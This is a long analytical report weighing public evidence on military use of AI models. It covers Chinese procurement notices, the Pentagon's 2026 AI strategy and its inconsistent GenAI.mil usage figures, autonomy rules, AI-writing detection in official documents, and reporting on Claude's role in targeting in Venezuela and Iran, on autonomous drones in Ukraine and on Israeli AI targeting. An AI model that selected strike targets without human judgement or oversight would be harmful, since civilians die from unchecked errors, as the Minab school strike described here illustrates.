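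An award is better evidence of adoption than a request, because a company has agreed to do the work, but it does not show that the company delivered, that the product passed inspection or that soldiers use it. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that performs well on a public contract may later win others by invitation or without competition, and the PLA does not publish those contracts. The public record may therefore contain many small trials and few of the larger purchases that followed the successful ones.

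McFaul and Bresnick go too far when they write that their findings "show that the PLA is deploying those models for military use cases". Their documents are mostly requests, and they concede in the same article that the notices do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. They were arguing for tighter restrictions in the week of a congressional discussion of chip export bills. Their policy position does not make their examples wrong, but describing requests as deployment helps their case.

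Other sources can partly fill the gap. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents for AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) and found that military researchers had trained Chinese AI systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike an RFP, which describes work that somebody wants done, such a paper describes work that researchers say they have done. Neither proves that a combat unit has the result.

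The House committees also had evidence from outside the procurement system. They reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Their report has a classified annex, which may contain more evidence.

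### Rigged bids and disguised chips

Suppliers sometimes deceive the PLA, and foreign researchers who rely on its records can repeat the resulting errors. In November 2025 the PLA banned several leading universities from its procurement programme for alleged bid-rigging, according to NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025). Three of them belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities close to the arms industry. NTD is part of the same media group as The Epoch Times, which fiercely opposes the Chinese government, but the report relies on notices from the PLA's procurement website.

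The PLA has also barred prominent cybersecurity companies from bidding. SecurityWeek reported that researchers linked this stricter enforcement to 2024 rules on competitive bidding for military equipment and to the new Cyberspace Force, which brought six of the cases they reviewed.

Rigged bidding would inflate CSET's figure of 3,789 bidders, because the figure would include companies that submitted losing bids only to make a competition look real. The list of winners would still be accurate, but it would be weaker evidence of which companies had the best technology.

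False descriptions of products are a more serious problem. Costello found that procurement records often disguised American AI chips by describing the servers that contained them as "domestic". If the practice is common, a researcher who counted purchases of "domestic" servers would overestimate how far the PLA has switched to Chinese chips. The contractors that Cheung studied claimed to use only Chinese hardware, and Costello's finding is a good reason to want proof of that.

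### Secret tenders and vanished notices

Public notices leave out classified purchases, which the PLA handles through a separate system. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reported on an agency that runs tenders for buyers and was among the ten biggest handling classified military projects in 2017. Foreign researchers cannot see classified tenders, which may well cover the AI systems that matter most in a war.

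Probasco and colleagues write that the RFPs in their study, though once public, "are no longer accessible online". Because of this and the documents' sensitivity, the researchers cite none individually and invite readers with questions to contact them. An outsider who doubts the translation of "target" in a particular notice therefore cannot easily check the original.

It is unclear who removed the notices, or why. Officials may have wanted to hide them from foreigners, or procurement sites may routinely delete old tenders. The first explanation would fit a wider pattern. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, found that Chinese authorities were publishing less and requiring commercial data providers to restrict foreign access. California Insider's *China's Reverse Firewall* reported that several Chinese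 ministries had blocked overseas visitors from their websites. Neither source documents such a block on the PLA's procurement site.

Foreign access had not ended by the summer of 2026. The House committees cited notices from that July, and NUDT posted its security test on its public website the same month. The notices documented as lost are older ones. Like the Project Maven records that the Pentagon deleted, they survive only if someone saved a copy in time.

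### Chinese and American openness compared

The two militaries reveal different parts of the process.

| Information | PLA | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements | Often detailed, in public notices | Often vague in award announcements; more detail in contract papers released after a lawsuit |
| Choice of AI model | Named in some notices | Developer usually named, but often not the model version |
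| Prices | Given in 73% of the AI award notices that CSET studied | Ceilings and money committed for many unclassified awards |
| Number of users | No comparable official total | Occasional totals, such as 1.3 million users of the department's AI |
| Outside checks | Very few | Auditors, courts, Congress and records requests |

The PLA is often more open than the Pentagon about what it wants to buy. Its procurement notices can show which Chinese models a unit wants on an isolated network, while the announcement of OpenAI's award named neither a task nor a model version. The comparison is not quite fair because it sets Chinese requests against American awards, and the Pentagon also publishes solicitations, some of them detailed.

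The market for AI probably explains part of the difference. Only a few American companies sell frontier models, and the Pentagon can negotiate with them directly. A Chinese military unit can download a model for free but then needs someone to install and adapt it. Hundreds of companies could do that, and a public notice is an easy way to reach them.

The American public record contains much more information about what happens after a purchase. Judge Lin's ruling described how Claude runs inside the Pentagon, and government auditors exposed gaps in the Pentagon's first AI inventory. The Chinese public has no similar way to find out whether a DeepSeek project worked. The PLA's published penalties against suppliers reveal problems with bidding, but not whether the software gave commanders bad advice.

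Comparing the number of notices would be misleading. If 50 PLA units each bought a server to run DeepSeek, they could generate 50 notices and still have far fewer users than the Pentagon's single GenAI.mil portal.

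## Strategies, doctrine and signs of AI writing in official documents

Procurement notices show what individual units want to buy. Governments also publish papers in which senior officials set out what their forces should do with AI. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers have been able to check these papers for signs that a language model helped write them.

A strategy sets goals and priorities. A directive is a standing order within a ministry that assigns duties and sets procedures. Doctrine is the official teaching on how forces fight, which officers learn in training and apply with judgement. None of these documents shows how AI is actually used, since strategies often describe capabilities that do not exist yet, officials can waive parts of a directive, and doctrine may lag behind practice by years. But leaders sometimes commit to specific goals and dates, which outsiders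 can check against later events.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The "any lawful use" rule at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Most of it is about speed, and in it Hegseth named seven projects to set the pace for everyone else.

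| Project | Area | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies find new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations using AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
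| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give 3 million staff access to leading models at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents quickly and securely |

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so Agent Network evidently puts AI agents close to decisions about attacks. Project Grant's description is abstract enough to fit almost any software for studying an adversary's reactions.

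Hegseth set many deadlines. Within 30 days, every service, combatant command and defence agency had to pick at least three further projects to follow the seven. CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", and the seven projects had six months to show users a first result. CDAO also had to arrange for troops to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. (The office became the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026, with the same mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).)

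The strategy also calls for new measurements, including how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on the usage and mission figures, and a military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI may have its budget reviewed. Commanders therefore have a financial reason to report high use, so the resulting numbers may overstate it.

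Apart from its deadlines, the strategy contains almost no numerical targets. It does not define "usage" or require anyone to report error rates. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not mention civilian harm or human control over the use of force. Other Pentagon policies cover those subjects, so their absence from a six-page memorandum doesn't prove the department has abandoned them. In *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the lawyers Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026) noted that Congress had just ordered the department to develop frameworks for AI security and ethics, and thought the department might carry out those orders in a way that favoured speed.

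The plan also has a classified annex covering other "special initiatives". Progress reports go to the department's own leaders, and the department is not required to publish them.

### Deadlines and later events

The Pentagon did not always meet the 30-day goal for new models on GenAI.mil. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its chatbot was coming to the portal. By June the company expected to launch in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Any model that OpenAI released to the public that spring therefore missed the deadline on the portal, though the Pentagon may have been quicker on other networks.

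GenAI.mil was also supposed to work at all classification levels. In September 2026, James Mazol, deputy under secretary for research and engineering, still described work on the secret and top-secret networks as a plan, telling a conference that "we're going to proliferate frontier models" there (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Other frontier models had been running on classified networks since 2024, so the portal's delay is weak evidence about classified use in general.

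Hegseth had more success with the contract rule. Officials had until early July to add the "any lawful use" clause, and the eight agreements the department announced in May already allowed "lawful operational use". Without the signed texts, outsiders cannot confirm that every AI contract contains the clause.

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that CDAO had invited companies to take part in Swarm Forge and planned a drone demonstration called "Crucible" for June. It is unclear whether the demonstration took place. If it did, its results would be much better evidence of military capability than the number of people who logged in to a chatbot, the figure the Pentagon has publicised most.

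### Counting GenAI.mil's users

Officials have announced usage figures for GenAI.mil every few weeks since it opened on 9 December 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Users | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Pentagon official | 1.1 million | |
| 23 April | Jacob Glassman, research and engineering | More than 1.2 million | 100,000 agents |
| 1 May | Press release | Over 1.3 million | "Tens of millions" of prompts, "hundreds of thousands" of agents |
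| 22 May (date reported) | Research and engineering office | 1.3 million | 57 million prompts, 6.9 million documents, 870,000 agent sessions |
| 12 June | Emil Michael | 1.5 million "every day" | More than 100,000 agents |
| 31 August | Press release | 1.7 million | |
| 22 September | James Mazol | 1.7 million | About 500,000 use AI almost daily |
| 24 September (date reported) | Chief AI officer | More than 2 million in one week | |

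The Department of War's May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reports "tens of millions" of prompts over five months. If that means between 20 million and 100 million, the average is 15 to 77 prompts per user.

CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported a LinkedIn post in which the research and engineering office gave a later total of 57 million prompts. This narrows the range to 44 prompts per user, or about two a week. Many people who use a chatbot for work would send 44 prompts in a day or two.

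These figures are hard to reconcile with Michael's claim, reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users in early February. If a million people had entered just one prompt each working day from then until 22 May, they would have produced more than 70 million prompts. Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users is more believable, and suggests that Michael treated a count of everyone who had ever used the portal as a count of daily users.

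Even half a million, about 29% of 1.7 million, looks high beside the May total. If 29% of the users in May had entered all 57 million prompts, each would have averaged only 1.3 per working day. Either heavy use grew a great deal over the summer, or the term "power user" includes people who enter few prompts.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports more users in a week than Mazol reported for the portal's whole existence, so the two figures cannot both be current counts of users. Mazol may have been repeating the August total, which the department published before ChatGPT and Grok brought in new people, or the 2 million could refer to visits. The Pentagon has not published definitions that would settle the matter.

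Michael and Mazol also gave different dates for the starting figure. Michael said in June that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December, just before the portal's growth. Mazol gave the same number for the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier.

The agent counts are even less reliable. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quoted Glassman's figure of 100,000. Eight days later the press release gave "hundreds of thousands", but in June the figure was back to "more than 100,000". The press release may have counted each time somebody started an agent. If there were 100,000 agents and 870,000 sessions, people used each agent fewer than nine times on average. The five-month period is also misleading, because Google added its agent-building tool to the portal only on 10 March, according to Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026).

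None of these numbers distinguishes prompts for job descriptions from prompts for war plans. Michael's examples were writing job descriptions and drafting yearly reports to Congress, which he said could take five hours instead of 200. He said he was talking about "the average employee", not "the warfighters in Central Command". Glassman recalled a short-staffed team that wrote a report to Congress with GenAI.mil and called it their best in five years. He did not identify the report, so members of Congress may have read it without knowing how it was written. Glassman also doubted that the department would ever have "cold, hard metrics" for the time it saved.

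If 1,000 military planners had each entered 20 prompts every working day until late May, they would have produced about 2.3 million prompts, only 4% of GenAI.mil's total. If they worked on a secret network, their prompts would not have been included in that total. Michael said that every combatant command now has access to AI. People still draw up target lists "independent of AI", he said, but AI can advise on the best time to strike. He gave no figures for this use, which is far more consequential than any he described on GenAI.mil.

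### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's best-known rules on military AI are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has chosen. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, both by the commander and by the person operating the weapon.

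According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive also requires realistic training, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and tests of the weapon's hardware and software. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need".

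Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the review happens. Breaking Defense quoted a statement that no weapon had been required to go through it. That could mean nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need a review, or every such weapon had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since ordered the department to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. Each notice must identify the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it is expected to last. The notices go to the committees, so the public still may not learn of a waiver.

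The directive is also a poor guide to the use of frontier models. An officer who asks a model to rank possible targets is using decision-support software. If a person then chooses the target and fires an ordinary missile, the missile does not become an autonomous weapon, even if the officer accepted the model's advice without checking it. *Defining Autonomy*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, considers treating a kill chain run by software as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

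President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. One purpose, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force. Gallego also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A published version would be one of the few clear signs of whether its rules now cover the advice commanders get from frontier models.

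### Chinese writings on "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military theorists describe modern war as passing through stages. Mechanised forces rely on engines and armour, while "informationized" forces rely on networks and data. "Intelligentized" forces would use AI throughout, from drones that coordinate their own attacks to software that helps commanders decide faster. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

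The term "intelligentized" does not show that the PLA uses frontier models, because it also covers image recognition, autonomous vehicles and logistics. Chinese leaders have not published a test for when a force becomes intelligentized, so outside observers cannot show that the PLA has missed the goal.

PLA doctrine is mostly secret. The PLA issued trial guidelines for joint operations in November 2020 but did not publish the text. Foreign researchers rely on textbooks, journal articles and newspaper commentary, whose writers may be explaining official policy, arguing for a change or trying to impress their superiors. These sources are good evidence of which ideas are respectable in the PLA, but much weaker evidence of what a brigade does on an exercise.

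According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), the Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power lists coding, answering questions to support decisions, and making synthetic content for influence operations as PLA uses for language models. These are a rival's judgements, and the Pentagon does not publish the intelligence behind them. The PLA's procurement notices include requests for similar tools.

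### Statements by intelligence agencies and the British government

Intelligence chiefs sometimes confirm, in very general terms, that their agencies use AI. In September 2024 William Burns, then director of the CIA, and Richard Moore, then head of Britain's MI6, wrote in the *Financial Times* that their services were using generative AI for tasks including summarising, coming up with ideas and finding key information in large amounts of data. They also said they were training AI to test the security of their own operations. This is strong evidence that use had begun, since neither man had an obvious reason to invent it, but they gave no numbers, model names or error rates.

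The CIA has said a little more about Osiris, a tool that summarises public and commercially available material and answers analysts' questions about it. Agencies can discuss such tools fairly safely because the source material is not secret, so public statements probably overrepresent this kind of work.

The National Security Agency's AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, publishes advice on protecting AI systems from attack. The advice shows how the agency thinks other organisations should run their models, but not whether its own analysts use a model to sort intercepted messages.

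Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 committed the government to a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons, with AI helping to speed up decisions. Outsiders may be able to check whether the government keeps this promise. Ministers could declare the web finished once a few systems were connected, so a convincing check would require details of which forces use it and what the AI does.

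### Share prices and a secret bomb

Officials choose what to put in a strategy or a speech, but other evidence becomes public without anyone deciding to release it. Atkinson and O'Bryan's study opens with the example of the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 used share prices to work out a secret ingredient of the new hydrogen bomb.

Alchian worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He knew that the bomb needed a fusion fuel, but not which one. A company supplying a large secret programme could expect higher profits, and people who knew or guessed this might buy its shares. Alchian compared the share prices of companies that produced metals the fuel might contain, and found that a lithium producer's had risen sharply. He concluded, correctly, that the fuel contained lithium. RAND soon withdrew his paper as a security risk.

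The method worked because Alchian had a narrow question with few possible answers, each of which implied a different movement in prices. Government use of AI is a much broader question. Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for signs of AI use in the style of official writing.

### Testing 3,068 official documents for AI writing

The researchers presented their study at a workshop in July 2026. They collected 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, taking at most 100 from each source in each of four years. Documents from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, served as a baseline. The others came from 2024, 2025 and 2026, up to 25 April.

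Each document was run through Pangram, a commercial program that splits a text into passages and labels each one as AI-written or not. A document's score is the share of its text that Pangram flags as AI-written. An average score of 10% for a source could mean that AI wrote all of one document in ten, or a tenth of every document.

In 2021 no source averaged more than 1%. By 2026 the Chinese sources together averaged 7% (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) and the American sources 5% (1% to 11%). The intervals overlap so much that the study is not good evidence that Chinese officials use AI more than American ones.

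| Source | Documents in 2026 | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, commentary | 100 | 16% | 14% (9–21%) |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 7% | 13% (7–19%) |
| Chinese science ministry | 42 | 4% | 11% (2–21%) |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 4% | 10% (4–17%) |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 4% | 8% (0–20%) |
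| Chinese State Council documents | 19 | 1% | 1% (0–2%) |
| Official Chinese policy commentary | 100 | 2% | 1% (0–2%) |
| *Federal Register*, the US government's journal | 86 | 0% | 1% (0–3%) |
| Other Chinese ministries' documents | 65 | 0% | 0% (0–1%) |
| White House science office | 5 | 0% | 0% (0–0%) |

Only the top four sources have a 2026 average clearly above zero, and two of them are military. *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, stands out most, with an average that rose from 1% in 2024 to 16% in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, so the newspaper may have used a DeepSeek model, but Pangram cannot identify which model wrote a passage. The drop to 14% in 2026 is well within the margin of error.

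Signs of AI writing in *Military Review* rose more steadily. GenAI.mil cannot explain the increase in 2025, because the portal opened only that December. Serving officers and outside researchers write most of the journal's essays, and they may have used AI at home. The increase therefore suggests that people who write on military subjects are using AI more, but it does not show that the Army gave them the tool.

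The 2021 baseline is the best part of the design. Pangram flagged almost none of the documents from that year, even though party newspapers and official announcements are full of stock phrases that a detector might mistake for AI writing. Formulaic prose alone is therefore unlikely to explain the later rise. The evidence is thinner for *PLA Daily*, which had only 29 documents from 2021.

Some of the zeros are also weak evidence. The researchers calculated the interval for the White House science office by repeatedly resampling the same five documents. All five scored zero, so the interval could only run from 0% to 0%. Finding no AI writing in five documents is compatible with AI having helped write as many as 45% of the office's publications.

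Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI writing appears closer to policymaking in China, where the internet regulator and the science ministry score highly, than in the United States, where it appears in journals and press material. This is the least convincing part of the study, because the regulator's documents include news and commentary as well as rules. One that Pangram flagged as entirely AI-written is an essay praising a new policy. Formal documents from China's State Council and other ministries score about as low as the *Federal Register*. In both countries, AI seems to help more with writing about policy than with writing legal text.

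Pangram performed well in independent tests, but most of those tests were not in Chinese, and the main evidence of its accuracy in Chinese comes from the company itself. The company also helped pay for the study. Detectors can fail on unfamiliar kinds of writing, and they cannot tell whether a model drafted a paragraph or only polished it. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge these problems and warn against accusing any single document's author of using AI.

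Anyone can test published text for signs of AI writing without the government's permission. This is a great advantage over the official AI inventories, which leave out the Pentagon. A research group could test the same sources every month and investigate any jump in the scores. But it would see only what governments publish. An officer who uses a model to plan an operation leaves no trace in *Military Review*, and a newspaper editor who wants to hide the use of AI can have someone rewrite the text.

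## Leaks and wartime reporting

Most public evidence that frontier models are used in real operations comes from people who had no permission to discuss it. Reporters have relied on unnamed officials, internal company files and, in Ukraine, the wreckage of weapons. A few named officials have also commented.

### The raid in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the government, Anthropic and Palantir did not immediately respond (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

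Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) added two unnamed sources, who said the military had used Claude during the operation and not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence, but the sources' description would also fit a model that summarised incoming messages for a headquarters.

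Anthropic would not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation. A senior administration official told Axios that the company had asked whether its software was used in the raid, in a way that implied it might disapprove. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon or Palantir, apart from "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

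In March a named Pentagon official, Emil Michael, gave his version on a podcast. He said that Anthropic had put the question to Palantir, and that Pentagon leaders then realised how much they depended on one supplier (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Michael had worried that the software might refuse a request in "the next fight like this one", a worry that makes little sense unless Claude had been useful in the raid. Amodei apparently meant this raid when he assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in an operation.

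Claude was therefore almost certainly used in the raid, but its role is unknown. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* quotes the Venezuelan defence ministry's figure of 83 people killed, but no published evidence connects Claude to any of those deaths.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) opens with the claim that Trump launched the attack "with the help of those very same tools". The article's evidence, however, describes general practice rather than a particular strike. Unnamed people confirmed that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle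 East, uses Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Centcom declined to comment on which systems it was using against Iran.

The claim grew as others repeated it. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, wrote that the three tasks took place "during the strikes". A Responsible Statecraft headline, *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*, credited Claude with a part in every strike of the first day. By September, The Intercept was citing the Journal for the claim that Centcom had used Claude "to execute its bombardment of Iran".

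Better evidence appeared within a week. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with Palantir's Maven Smart System. They said Maven was helping to find and rank targets in Iran in real time. Claude was built into it, and two of them said most parts of the military used Maven and Claude together daily. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* summarises another report, in which two sources said the United States had used Claude in the opening attack and was still using it.

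The Post also reported, according to The Decoder, that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, in order of importance. "The system" here is Maven as a whole, not Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on to Maven, which could combine data and assess bomb damage before language models existed. By this account, Claude helps Maven's parts work together but does not directly recommend targets.

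CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a larger role for language models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said the models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts work out an enemy's intentions. An unnamed NGA official said they had made targeting five times faster. Both spoke to the journalist Katrina Manson for a book on Maven.

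Both accounts can be right. A model that never proposes a target may still affect which ones an analyst examines first. "Target identification" could mean turning an officer's question into a database search, or it could mean naming a building to bomb. There is strong evidence that the military used Claude in the Iran campaign, but only weak evidence that Claude chose targets.

Officials confirmed less. About two weeks into the war, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that "advanced AI tools" had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not name a system. In April, Cooper spoke of meeting teams who used AI "every single day" (The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). Senior officials eventually named Maven. According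 to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, they said the Pentagon had relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. Defense One reports the Pentagon's preliminary finding that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, which fenced it off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners pick targets faster than they could check them. That may be so, but an out-of-date record could also have misled planners working slowly without AI. Nobody has shown that Claude handled this target, and Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether it had.

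### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Reports in August 2026 described a different kind of AI, a fully autonomous drone used in the war in Ukraine. On 6 July the Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation and its evidence that no person chose the drone's final target.

The drone had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. It carried an Nvidia minicomputer of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that they said listed the kinds of objects it was trained to attack. An operator apparently sent the drone towards the petrol station, and it then selected a target there, such as a propane tank.

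The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. The claim about how it chose its target depends on the code and on Ukrainian experts, whose country is at war with Russia. The American reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

This was not a leak, and the drone did not carry a frontier model, which would need far more computing power. The Intercept still cited the investigation in a passage about American technology companies and military killing, and did not mention that the drones were Russian.

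Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar. The test reportedly took place around mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has confirmed separate tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets on its own. Because he was describing his own country's tests, his statement carries more weight than an accusation against an enemy would.

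Once a weapon lands, the army that built it cannot classify the wreckage, which gives wreckage an advantage over every other source of evidence. But investigators can recover only the AI inside the weapon, not a chatbot used in a headquarters.

### Israel's commercial AI in numbers

The best public figures on wartime use over time come from Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, examined internal company data on the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to a longer version, the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, the reporters also interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and more than a dozen current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most of these interviewees spoke anonymously.

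Other outlets had published figures from leaked documents a few weeks earlier. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported on purchases of OpenAI's GPT-4 that began in August 2023. DCD's *Microsoft deepened relationship with Israel's military during Israel-Gaza war* summarises the Guardian's figures, and TechCentral.ie's *Leaked documents reveal close ties between Microsoft and Israeli military* (2025) summarises figures from Drop Site News.

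| What the military used | Change | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI AI tools | Nearly 200 times higher | March 2024, against just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 | Mednick and colleagues |
| AI and machine learning tools | 64 times higher | Wartime, against September 2023 | DCD |
| GPT-4 | 20 times higher | Since October 2023, against before the war | +972 Magazine |
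| Data stored with Microsoft | Doubled, to over 13.6 petabytes | Up to July 2024 | Mednick and colleagues |
| Cloud storage | Up 60% | First six months of war, against the four months before | DCD |
| Cloud storage | Up more than 155% | June 2023 to April 2024 | TechCentral.ie |
| Microsoft's servers | Up almost two-thirds | First two months of war | Mednick and colleagues |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different products and periods, and some compare peaks while others compare averages. The large multiples for AI are harder to interpret because the reports give no starting number. If the military had made 500 requests in a quiet week before the war, 200 times as many would be 100,000, but if it had made 50,000, the wartime figure would be 10 million. The military had also been buying GPT-4 for only about two months when the war began, so some of the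 growth would probably have happened without the war as staff got used to a new product.

The doubling of stored data is probably a better single measure of how the war changed Israel's dependence on Microsoft than the 200-fold increase, because storage also has an absolute figure.

Even so, the AP figures have an advantage over the Pentagon's counts of GenAI.mil users because they came from internal company records and the customer did not choose which months to publish. The records also listed at least 635 subscriptions under particular divisions, units, bases or project code words. The full list would show which parts of the army had bought the service, a level of detail that no official inventory offers for any military. The reporters saw a three-year, $133 million contract that began in 2021 and made Israel Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States.

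An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and that staff could then check the results against its own targeting systems. According to TechCentral.ie, translation tools and OpenAI's models on Azure made up nearly three-quarters of total military use. One officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. The military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target.

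The replies were carefully limited. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which is consistent with the documents because the military bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft. Microsoft declined to comment to the AP. Three months later, according to Fortune, Microsoft acknowledged its role in the war but said it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The Israeli military refused to answer detailed questions about commercial AI, but said that its tools produced targets faster without losing accuracy and that analysts and senior officers examined each target independently.

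The AP also investigated a November 2023 Israeli airstrike that killed three girls and their grandmother in a car in southern Lebanon. A military spokesperson denied that AI systems were used during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

### Targeting systems and a model trained on intercepts

Israel's best-known military AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, are purpose-built. Gospel, in use since 2021, sorts intelligence to suggest targets. Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets, and an Israeli intelligence source recalled spending 20 seconds on each. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the army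 knew of a 10% error rate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

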